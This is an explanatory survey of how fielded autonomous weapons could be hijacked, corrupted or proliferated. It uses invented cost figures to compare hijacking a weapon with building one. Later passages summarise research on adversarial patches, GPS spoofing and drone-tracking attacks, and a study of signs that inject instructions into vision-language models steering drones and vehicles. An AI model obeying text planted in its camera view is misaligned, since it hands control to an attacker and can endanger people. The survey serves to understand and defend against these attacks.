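# Hijacking and spread of autonomous weapons already in service

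## What are fielded autonomous military systems, and how can control of them be lost?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A few such weapons have been in service since the 1990s. During the war between Russia and Ukraine, small, fairly inexpensive drones began to carry software that performs some of these tasks, and armies began to use related software to find targets for people to approve. These are fielded systems, held by operating forces, rather than prototypes or plans. Their owners could lose control of them if an enemy, a criminal or an insider interfered with the weapons, or if their software reached users who disregard the laws of war (international humanitarian law, including the duties to spare civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm).

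### Definition and degrees of human control

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", according to the text the Federation of American Scientists published at the time. The department last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which adds that international forums have no agreed definition.

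This is a functional definition, based on what the machine does regardless of how sophisticated it is. The key word is "select". A weapon that flies into an area and attacks whichever tank it finds there selects its target, even if its software is crude, whereas a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has pointed out does not.

Human control over such weapons comes in degrees. With the most control, a person approves each attack. With less, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the least, nobody intervenes after launch, though people have normally set limits beforehand, such as the area and the kinds of target. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, warns that control in the second case may be illusory, because the supervisor has to monitor, understand and override a machine that acts faster than human attention can follow. Approving each attack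 can also provide little real control if the person has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

Official policy does little to settle where on this range a weapon should fall. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June 2026 a Senate committee tried to define it in its draft defence bill. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares the phrase with the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of the three phrases requires a person to approve each attack. Writers on the subject add to the confusion by routinely treating semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons as the same thing, according to Just Security.

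The American definition is being revised, after a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The narrower term "decision-support system" refers to software that recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person.

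### What is in service and on trial in 2026

Air defence has a strong case for autonomy because the targets are fast and are often machines themselves. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes interceptors with AI guidance that Ukraine has built against Russian jet-powered drones. A Swedish company went further in a public demonstration reported in July 2026, showing a half-kilogram interceptor that works autonomously by default, with an optional radio link, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*.

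Loitering munitions fly over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. They differ in how much control people have over them. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose position nobody knew at launch, so it fully meets the definition. The American Switchblade is also a loitering munition, but GIGA lists it as one that keeps a person in the decision.

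Drones that guide themselves only in the last stretch of flight are far more numerous. A pilot flies the drone by radio and picks the target, then software tracks the target and steers the final approach. Russian jamming drove this development because it kept cutting pilots off from their drones at the moment of attack. Trench Art, a site that follows the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range Ukrainian drones to 2025 and on mid-range ones to 2026. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons by the definition above, because a person selects the target.

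Decision-support systems have no warhead. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-written rules. Current ones learn from data and draw on satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and social media. In Ukraine, a module of the battlefield-management system Delta analyses live video. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that it detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds per target. By his count, more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front. The Strategist adds that some of the targeting systems that makers rushed into the war did not work well.

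CSIS's earlier survey, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules still forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, although one manufacturer there has run a single test of full autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step.

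Gwara Media (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Russia began to enable AI control in two types of attack drone in 2026. The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, where a drone with an experimental targeting system exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the onboard software chose the final target, but that the drone hit a wall instead. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. All of this information reached the press through Ukraine, a party to the war. The missing antenna is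 good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of which target the software had chosen.

In trials elsewhere, drones have carried out parts of an attack themselves while a person approved the strikes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes a January 2026 trial in Florida in which one operator set objectives and authorised the strikes for three drones, which then flew to three separate targets and hit them. The manufacturer, Auterion (2026), called it the first such strike by a company with small expendable drones. In a British trial in Wales, eight drones picked their own targets and a person only gave the go-ahead, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026).

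In January 2026, a small drone in Sweden chose and struck a target without a person approving the strike. The test took place at a winter demonstration held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and the technology press reported it that September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) gives the fullest account. Flying over a snowy range, the drone spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had set the limits of the mission and started it, and a standby pilot stayed connected throughout but did not intervene. The mission area came from a map drawn by a person, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). "NATO-backed" refers only to the software company, Scaleout, winning a place in NATO's start-up accelerator in February 2025 (Uppsala University,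 *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025). BAE's own press release did not mention the strike. The test shows that a small drone can select a target on board, on a controlled range and within limits set by people, but not how often it would choose wrongly among civilian vehicles.

The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners had received near-term deadlines.

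### The parts of an armed drone

Almost any armed drone with some autonomy has the same seven parts, and each can be attacked in a different way. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), Scaleout's account of a drone it tested in cold weather in Sweden, is a convenient guide to these parts. The aircraft and target types it describes differ from those in the press reports, so it may cover a different flight.

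A drone gets all its information about the outside world from its sensors, usually a camera, often a heat camera, and a receiver for satellite positioning. The recognition model, a program trained on many example images, labels what it finds in the camera picture, for example as a "radar vehicle", and gives each label a degree of confidence. It can recognise only what resembles its training examples, so snow or new camouflage makes it less accurate.

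Navigation software estimates where the drone is and where the marked object is on the ground. Single estimates are noisy, so Scaleout's software averages many of them, and in field tests the result settled to within one or two metres of the true position. Satellite signals help but are easy to disrupt, and Beskrestnov expects jamming to make satellite navigation impossible over all of Russia as well as Ukraine.

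The mission software controls the weapon's actions. It stores the limits that people set, scores candidate targets, stores a target's last position if it drops out of view, and applies the rule on human approval. A Danish drone described by Nordic Defence Sector prompts a person to confirm the target, and destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio link for long. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, has left out automatic firing. A company representative says in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that "we can enable it" once troops have more experience with the guns. A single setting can therefore be the only difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one, and anyone who can alter the mission software can alter the degree of human control.

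The data link is the radio connection that carries video and reports from the drone and orders to it. Scaleout's drone uses a link when it has one and otherwise stores its findings for later. The command network, at the other end of the link, consists of the computers and staff that plan missions, merge reports from many drones and send instructions. Delta is part of such a network.

Recognition models become outdated quickly in a war, so the owner has to keep updating them. Scaleout's system can send a new model to one drone or a whole swarm without anyone handling the aircraft, and it can combine what separate units have learned into a common model. When one battalion's drones encounter a new kind of camouflage, what they learn can improve every other battalion's drones. The same update channel would spread a software flaw to all of them just as efficiently.

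### Two ways of losing control, and accidents

An owner can lose control of a particular system through compromise, which is any unauthorised interference that changes what the system does or who controls it. The other kind of loss is proliferation, in which the software or the knowledge behind it spreads to a new holder. The owner keeps every weapon but loses the monopoly on what it can do. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the recognition software in the wreck of the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and readable. Russia had not lost control of any other drone, but its enemy could now study how this one recognised things. Readable code alone does not provide a working copy of the weapon. Each kind of loss can also lead to the other. For example, someone with a captured copy can search it for flaws that the owner's remaining weapons share.

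Attackers who target the system itself may have different aims, some much harder to achieve than others. The easiest is to disable the system. Fortune (2025) reported from the front in Ukraine that Russian jammers drown out radio signals, causing drones to veer off course or fall from the sky. The attacker needs a strong enough transmitter in the right place but no knowledge of the software.

Deceiving a system requires more of the attacker, who has to know which false inputs it will accept. The simplest example is a dummy tank that the recognition model classifies as real. Another is spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as true. A drone that receives false satellite positions, for instance, may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. The software is intact and works as designed, but the information it receives is false.

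An attacker who corrupts a system makes it behave wrongly while its owner still appears to control it. For example, someone could tamper with a recognition model before an update goes out, so that the drones ignore one type of vehicle. The drones would take off, report and return as usual, and the owner may blame bad weather for the missed targets. Such tampering normally requires access to the software or to the people and companies that supply it.

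Commandeering a system means taking control of it and directing it to one's own ends, and is usually the hardest kind of attack. For example, an intruder in the command network might send an armed drone against the troops that launched it. The intruder would have to give orders that the drone accepts, understand the drone well enough to use it, and keep the owner from taking it back. However, a badly protected radio link could make a particular drone easier to commandeer than to corrupt.

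An autonomous weapon can cause an accident without being attacked. DevDroid left out automatic firing because its software might not tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one in the same uniform, and a gun that made that mistake would still be under its owner's full control. The American directive's list of causes of failure includes human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyber attack. Grouping them makes sense for designers, who must guard against all of them, but a fault occurs whenever conditions happen to trigger it, whereas an attacker can wait for the worst moment and use the same weakness on many weapons at once. It may be difficult to tell afterwards whether a fault or an attack caused an incident, and an enemy could benefit from the doubt. In 2026 Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking the Pentagon whether it had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous-weapon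 incidents so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights abroad.

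## Is it easier to take over an autonomous weapon than to build one?

An enemy or armed group that wants autonomous weapons can make them, get them from a supplier, or take over weapons that someone else has already deployed. One argument that takeover is the easiest route is that it takes the least work. A builder has to design the weapon, test it, manufacture it in useful numbers, hide the work from anyone who would stop it, and move the weapons to the place of attack. A hijacker needs access to an existing force and one usable flaw in it. The owner has already designed, tested and built the weapons, and may also have armed them and moved them to the front.

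The claim is that gaining control of a fielded weapon is easier on average than making an equivalent one, counting failed attempts and weighing money, time and the risk of discovery together. It applies only to commandeering a weapon. Corrupting one usually takes less effort but doesn't give the attacker a weapon.

### Concealment, access and the single flaw

Building a significant military force today is "inherently slow and visible" because many people have to work on it for a long time, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups might seize power. The difficulty grows with the size of the force, and a factory that makes thousands of drones is much harder to hide than a workshop that makes a dozen.

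Security tests of US weapons provide some evidence that breaking into one can be easy. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another system kept out remote users but failed to stop insiders, or outsiders who could physically reach it. To hijack that system, an attacker would have had to recruit an insider or get someone within reach of it, perhaps as a visitor on a tour. The tests are old, and someone who can control a weapon's computers during a test may still be unable to direct the weapon in battle.

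A defender has to find nearly every bug in a program, because an attacker can use any one that remains. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this with an imaginary large program containing a million bugs, each of which a tester would meet once in a billion hours. An attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing will find about one bug. By Anderson's count, a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 bugs but has only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's. His stated assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, so his error understates the attacker's advantage.

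Anderson also listed some things that could help the defender. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred affects security, in which case the attacker needs about a hundred times as much effort. One fix may remove many related bugs. Designers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Anderson thought this unlikely for commercial software, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whom software companies want to attract. Weapon makers depend less on such developers, so they can do this more easily, although GAO found that the amount of software in American weapons was growing exponentially.

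To take over a weapon, an attacker needs a complete path from access to control, which may run through several flaws. Security specialists often say that an attacker needs only one flaw, but Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that many good defences leave flaws in place and make them less useful. Dividing a system into compartments, for example, can force an attacker to chain several flaws together. In a drone built this way, a flaw in the video software would not by itself give access to the mission software that controls the weapon.

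Klincewicz (2018), in *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*, argues more sweepingly that any machine good enough to replace soldiers will inevitably be hackable, because it will need very complex software, which always contains bugs that hackers can exploit. The step from bugs to hackability is weak. Nobody can guarantee that a large program is free of bugs, but an attacker may still not find one that gives command of the weapon, or may not be able to afford the search. Klincewicz also excludes loitering munitions, missile defences and stationary gun turrets, which make up much of what armed forces have fielded.

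### Three classes of weapon

How much a hijacker saves depends on what the weapon costs to make and how else the hijacker could get one. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge, 2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, groups autonomous weapons into improvised ("minimum viable product"), off-the-shelf ("military off-the-shelf") and highly specialised ("boutique") classes. Drawing on published material and interviews with three experts, it assesses how likely each class is to spread and how serious the effect would be. The paper does not compare building with hijacking, but the reasons it gives are directly relevant to that comparison.

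Improvised weapons combine homemade and commercial parts with freely available software. They are the most likely to spread, especially to non-state actors, because the necessary skills are common. The paper gives the example of a hobbyist who learned to program to build a cat flap that locks when the cat brings home prey. Software that recognises tanks is not much harder to make if there are only two kinds of tank in the city. The paper rates the impact of these weapons as medium in its introduction, but as generally low in small attacks in a later chapter, because they are fragile and stronger armies have better ways to do the same job. Large numbers would still cause trouble. Islamic State reputedly halted Iraqi forces' operations in December 2016 by using 70 armed drones against them almost at once.

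A hijacker saves little by stealing weapons of this kind. The main obstacle to building them is scale. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a non-state actor could buy and convert very large quantities of drones without leaving "a significant footprint". Improvised weapons can also recognise only a limited range of targets. Except in simple settings, small states and armed groups probably cannot collect enough training images for every target a weapon might meet.

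Off-the-shelf weapons are finished products of the arms industry. According to RUSI's summary of the paper, they are slightly less likely to spread than improvised weapons but would have more impact, particularly in large numbers. The main limit is whether buyers can afford them, and buyers also need an organisation able to use them. The main alternatives to hijacking such a weapon are buying it or receiving it as a gift. Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis in Yemen, and a group with such a sponsor has little reason to attempt a hijacking.

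Highly specialised weapons, such as the drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters, cost billions of dollars to develop. O'Neill and colleagues consider these weapons unlikely to spread, because few countries can afford them and those countries want to keep them to themselves. They also consider them the most destabilising if they did spread. A successful hijacker would save the most by taking over this kind of weapon, because the hijacker could not build one and nobody is selling them. However, the paper describes these weapons as difficult to operate, and a hijacker would not get the owner's trained staff, maintenance or supplies along with the aircraft.

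The paper dates from February 2024, before Ukraine put AI guidance on large numbers of short-range drones. Cheap weapons have become more capable since then, so building an autonomous weapon is probably more attractive than the paper's ratings imply.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in the following example is invented. It shows which quantities matter, and the results are not estimates for any real weapon.

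Suppose an advanced autonomous weapon costs $20 million to design and test, and each copy then costs $50,000 to make. Building 1,000 of them costs $70 million in total, or $70,000 per weapon. An attacker instead spends $10 million trying to take over another army's fleet of 1,000 similar weapons, 60 percent of which have the flaw the attack exploits. If the attempt works, the attacker gains 600 weapons.

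If the attempt were certain to succeed, each of those weapons would cost the attacker $16,667. Since it may fail, the expected cost per weapon is $16,667 divided by the chance of success. At a 50 percent chance it is $33,333, and at a 10 percent chance it is $166,667. Takeover is cheaper than building when the expected cost is below $70,000, which requires a chance of success above about 24 percent.

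In general, takeover is cheaper per weapon when

chance of success > cost of the attempt ÷ (weapons gained × cost of building one).

The term in brackets is what the attacker would have had to spend to build the same weapons, which is $42 million here. Dividing $10 million by $42 million gives the 24 percent.

An attacker content with 20 crude weapons at $4,500 each could build them for $90,000. The takeover costs $10 million whether or not it works, and even if it were certain to succeed, each hijacked weapon would cost nearly four times as much as a crude one. Takeover therefore can't be cheaper, whatever its chance of success. It would be an even worse bargain if the fleet under attack consisted of 20 such crude weapons. The attacker would gain 12 of them, worth $54,000, so an attempt that cost more than that would lose money even if it were sure to work.

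So taking over an autonomous weapon is easier than building one if the weapon is advanced, but harder if it is crude. The cost of finding and exploiting a flaw does not fall in proportion to the weapon's price, so it is worth paying only for an expensive weapon or a very large number of cheap ones. Crude drones may be badly protected, and a hijacker with simple equipment might then capture one for very little money. But that would save the attacker only a few thousand dollars on a weapon that was easy to build anyway.

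The comparison with crude weapons treats all weapons as equal, which biases it against takeover. An advanced weapon may fly farther, resist jamming and recognise more targets. Assuming success is certain, takeover could be the better bargain if one advanced weapon is more useful than about four crude ones. At a 24 percent chance of success, it would have to be as useful as about 16. However, the $10 million would also pay for more than 2,200 crude weapons, if the attacker could hide them.

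The 24 percent also depends on what the attacker would otherwise do. A builder who wanted only 600 advanced weapons would pay about $83,000 for each, because the design cost would be spread over fewer copies, so takeover would need only a 20 percent chance of success. If the attacker could buy the same weapon for $50,000, takeover would need a 33 percent chance. A builder who ignores the laws of war may save money on testing and safeguards, which also raises the chance of success a hijacker needs.

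An average over many attempts is useful for a state that can afford to fail several times. A group with only $10 million, however, could not even finish designing the advanced weapon. If a takeover attempt had a 24 percent chance of success, the group would have about a three-in-four chance of losing everything, but takeover would still be its only route to advanced weapons if nobody would sell or give them to it. The asymmetry may therefore matter most to attackers with moderate means and a high tolerance for failure.

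### How a shared flaw changes the price

Anderson pointed out that the first copy of a software package may cost millions while later copies cost very little. The same is often true of attacks on software. Once an attacker has found a flaw and developed a way to exploit it, using it on a second weapon with the same software may cost almost nothing. Someone building weapons has to pay for every airframe and engine.

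So the share of the fleet with the flaw matters as much as the cost of the attempt. The table reuses the invented figures for the advanced weapon and changes only that share.

| Share of the fleet with the flaw | Weapons gained | Cost per weapon if success is certain | Chance of success needed to beat building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | $10,000 | 14% |
| 60% | 600 | $16,667 | 24% |
| 30% | 300 | $33,333 | 48% |
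| 10% | 100 | $100,000 | Takeover is never cheaper |

The break-even point is 143 weapons, so hijacking fewer than that would cost more than building them, even if the attempt were certain to succeed. This makes hijacking less attractive for the most specialised weapons if their owner has only a few dozen, although each of those would cost far more than $70,000 to build, which would lower the break-even point.

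Common software lets the owner develop and update a whole fleet's software once, but it also lets an attacker use one flaw against many weapons. Forethought warns that if designers in a hurry reuse software across most military systems, a few vulnerabilities might be enough to compromise most of the autonomous ones. Its warning is about future forces, and it considers today's systems neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. But drones in service today can already share a flaw if they run the same software.

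An attacker won't be able to reach every weapon that has the flaw, because some of the 600 will be in storage, switched off or out of radio contact. If the attacker can reach only half of them, the attempt yields 300 weapons and needs a 48 percent chance of success. The cost per weapon also depends on how the attacker gains access. An intruder in the command network might reach hundreds of weapons at once, whereas an attacker who needs a transmitter near each drone has to pay again for every capture, even if all the drones have the same flaw.

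Having to pass several barriers also lowers an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 60 percent chance at each of three independent barriers has about a 22 percent chance of passing all three. That is just below the 24 percent needed in the original example, so Gaynor's point about chained flaws is enough to reverse the result.

### Brief control and the owner's response

The example ignores that a hijacker keeps a weapon only until the owner takes it back, whereas a builder keeps it until it is used up or destroyed. If the owner regains control after the attacker has used 150 of the 600 weapons, each one used costs the attacker $66,667 even if the takeover was sure to work. The attacker would then need a 95 percent chance of success to do better than building. Losing control quickly matters less with a loitering munition already in the air, since it destroys itself in its first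 attack and the hijacker may need it for only a few minutes.

How long an intruder keeps control depends first on whether anybody notices. In tests that GAO reviewed, one team worked inside a weapon system for several weeks without being caught. Another team rebooted a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. These cases suggest that a careful intruder could wait a long time. But turning a drone against its owner's troops reveals the intrusion, and the hijacked fleet is then likely to be useful only while the confusion lasts.

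After discovering an intrusion, the owner can cancel the stolen access credentials, repair the flaw and remove the hostile software, which Lawfare describes as relatively straightforward. Weapons are harder to repair than office computers. Officials on one American programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular places. In the meantime, the owner can ground the fleet or shut down its data links. That would end the hijacking, but the owner would also lose some use of the weapons, which helps the enemy.

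The attacker also uses up the flaw by exploiting it. A builder who has already paid for the design can make another 1,000 advanced weapons for $50,000 each. A hijacker who wants more weapons has to find another flaw in a fleet whose owner is now on guard. Even if the second attempt also cost only $10 million and could also capture 600 weapons, it would need a 33 percent chance of success to match the builder's cost per weapon. Takeover is therefore better suited to a single attack than to supplying an army through a long war.

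### The cost of secrecy and of precise effects

The need to stay hidden limits how far an attacker can speed up a takeover by spending more. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that secret operations against computer systems must trade off speed, intensity of effects, and control over the target, so gaining in one tends to mean losing in the other two. Finding flaws takes time, and reaching more systems or causing more damage raises the risk of discovery. Taking over a large fleet requires both intense effects and close control, so on this theory it should be slow, which would reduce the time saved by hijacking weapons instead of building them.

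Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict, which involved election interference, sabotage and economic disruption. None of them involved taking over weapons, so they support applying the theory to drones only indirectly. Healey (2022) replied that the theory ignored several key factors. In response, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that secret operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. An army that needs to disable enemy drones on a particular morning has such a goal.

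Some of the delay may come from how attackers are organised. Operations by US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, often take weeks or months when they could help within hours, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The article attributes this to an organisation modelled on patient intelligence work rather than to the technology. If that is right, a better-organised attacker could be faster than past operations suggest, but would still need a flaw to exploit.

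Slayton (2017) accepts in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that breaking into information systems is fairly cheap, but argues that causing a particular physical effect is much harder. The attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that run it, and engineers often pass that knowledge on without writing it down. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the software the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mainly because of the intelligence they needed, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

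The centrifuges are an imperfect comparison for an autonomous weapon because they had no built-in function for wrecking themselves, whereas an armed drone already has software for finding and striking targets. A hijacker who can issue valid orders may not need to understand how the drone carries them out. But the hijacker still has to know which orders are valid, and owners tend to keep that secret. It is unsettled whether AI will make this knowledge easier to obtain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's.

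Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on its value to each side, as Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* In the Stuxnet case, the perceived value of stopping or protecting the nuclear programme greatly exceeded what either side spent. The cost per weapon can be especially misleading when the attacker wants a political shock. Klincewicz expects weaker opponents to prefer hacking because a small tactical strike can have large strategic consequences. For such an attacker, one hijacked weapon in front of cameras might justify the entire $10 million, even if the owner regained control of the other 599 within the hour.

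### Corrupting instead of commandeering

Many attackers only want the enemy's weapons to fail, so they do not have to command, supply or keep them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt to make the same 600 advanced weapons miss their targets costs $2 million, and that replacing the weapons would cost their owner $30 million. If success forced the owner to write them off, the attempt would cost less than the expected damage at any chance of success above about 7 percent.

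That comparison overstates the attacker's gain, because the owner still has the weapons and can use them again after repairing the software. The owner loses the use of the fleet for some days or weeks, which may matter little in a quiet month but be decisive during an offensive. The comparison also leaves out the attacker's other ways to disable the fleet, such as jamming it or shooting it down, and jamming may be even cheaper than corrupting the software.

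Corruption can also make sense for an attacker with crude weapons. An armed group could build drones for a few thousand dollars each and spend the rest of its money making a stronger enemy's air defences unreliable for one night. It would not need to capture an advanced weapon or learn to operate one.

How much easier it is to corrupt a weapon than to take it over depends on how subtle the corruption has to be. In some of the tests that GAO reviewed, scanning a weapon system, which requires little expertise, caused parts of it to shut down. Making a weapon fail in a chosen way without its owner noticing is much harder. Stuxnet was an attack of that kind, and it was expensive even though it did not take the centrifuges away from Iran.

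## How can a fielded system be corrupted or commandeered, and does autonomy make it easier?

The resources an attack requires and what it can achieve both depend on how the attacker gets in. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) sorts attacks on civilian drones by whether they go through the hardware, software, communication equipment or sensors. An attacker can also reach an autonomous weapon through its trained model, its software suppliers or the command network. Some of these routes are open while the weapon is in flight and others only before launch, and this difference largely determines whether autonomy helps the attacker or the owner.

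### Data links and navigation signals

A remotely controlled drone carries out any order its receiver accepts as genuine. To commandeer it by radio, an attacker needs a strong enough signal, the message format the drone expects, and a way past any check it makes on the sender. Jamming requires only the strong signal. The check on the sender is normally the main obstacle to a takeover. If a drone accepts only orders with a valid cryptographic signature, the attacker has to steal the secret key, find a flaw in the software that checks signatures, or break into the ground station that issues the orders. Some civilian drones also use WiFi, mobile-phone networks or satellites, according to Rout and Kumar, which gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw.

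Listening to a link is easier than controlling it. Someone who intercepts a drone's video learns where its camera is pointing but cannot send the drone commands.

An attacker can crudely steer a drone by spoofing its satellite positions, because the drone may correct an error that does not exist and fly where the attacker wants. A drone sent to strike fixed coordinates will then hit somewhere else. The attacker needs a transmitter within range but no access to the drone's software. Spoofing cannot give the weapon a new type of target, so it is better suited to making a weapon miss than to commandeering it.

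Autonomy adds a danger because the weapon's owner often relies on a limit on where it is allowed to attack. If the weapon's position data is false, its software may place it inside the permitted area after it has left. It could then attack a vehicle of the right type in a place its owner never intended.

### Misleading inputs to the recognition model

A recognition model can mislabel an object that any person would recognise. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slight changes to pictures led trained models to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. An attacker makes such a picture by using a copy of the model, or a substitute for it, to calculate which changes push the output most strongly towards a wrong label. The same calculation can produce a pattern to print and stick on a vehicle.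 In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks calls this "passive hacking", because the attacker deceives the weapon without altering it and only has to put something where its camera will see it.

Printed patterns have worked much less well outdoors than patterns added to images by computer. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tried to hide a Jeep from a drone. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep and drove it through woodland and open desert while the drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When they added the patterns to the footage by computer, detection fell to nearly zero in all three recognition models they tested. The printed patterns interfered with detection only below roughly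 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. The team knew everything about the models, which an enemy usually would not.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a pattern that hid a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames would still let it be detected once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to follow it. They concluded that cheaper, more ordinary ways of hiding often work better. They studied only hiding, so their results are little evidence of whether an enemy could make a weapon attack something harmless.

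More recent experiments have given mixed results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce. In simulation, the decals never raised an object detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control decal of the same size. Much of the apparent success of such attacks on detectors came from covering part of the vehicle with anything at all. The printed decals had no detectable effect in a physical test, but the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the test does not show that the decals fail. Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a similar gap between digital and physical results, and one in which patterns on and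 near cars did affect an overhead detector.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports much higher success rates, 66 to 73 percent against three families of models, for camouflage that covers a vehicle. The physical tests used a 1:18 scale model car. An army would have to cover a real vehicle in the pattern and keep it clean, and the enemy would choose the camera's height and angle.

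Tracking software may be easier to mislead at close range. Some consumer drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the camera picture and moving so that the box stays the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used umbrellas printed with patterns that made the box shrink, so the drone moved closer, as it would if the person were walking away. When the researchers had full knowledge of the tracking model, their best patterns brought the drone from 6 to 12 metres away to within half a metre in every test. In these tests, someone carried the drone along the ground for safety instead of flying it. The researchers also used the umbrellas to capture or crash consumer drones in flight without knowing the drones' software.

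A munition diving at a tank does not keep a set distance from it, so drawing the munition closer would achieve nothing, and the tracking error itself is more relevant. Most of the AI guidance on Ukrainian drones tracks a target that a pilot has picked, and a pattern that pulled the tracking box onto the ground beside the vehicle might cause a miss. The umbrella experiments do not show whether this would work at the speed and distance of an attack.

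Some developers plan a robot's actions with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. These models have a different weakness, in that they may treat words in the camera picture as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording, colour and placement of signs to exploit this. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of attempts against a drone tracking system (the paper's conclusion gives 93 percent) and in 72.8 percent against a system that chose emergency landing sites. Against a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 percent of the time. The attackers could not see inside the models but knew the developer's standing instructions to them.

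Such a sign comes closer to commandeering than a misleading pattern does, because it can specify what the machine should do. Burbano and colleagues note that the attack does not work on simpler recognition models, which cannot follow written instructions. It therefore threatens few of the weapons described so far, but it could matter if makers put vision-language models in charge of missions. Telling these models to ignore all text would create other failures. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes driving tests in which an unprotected model followed an advertisement telling it to turn right and also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

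### Poisoned training data and backdoors

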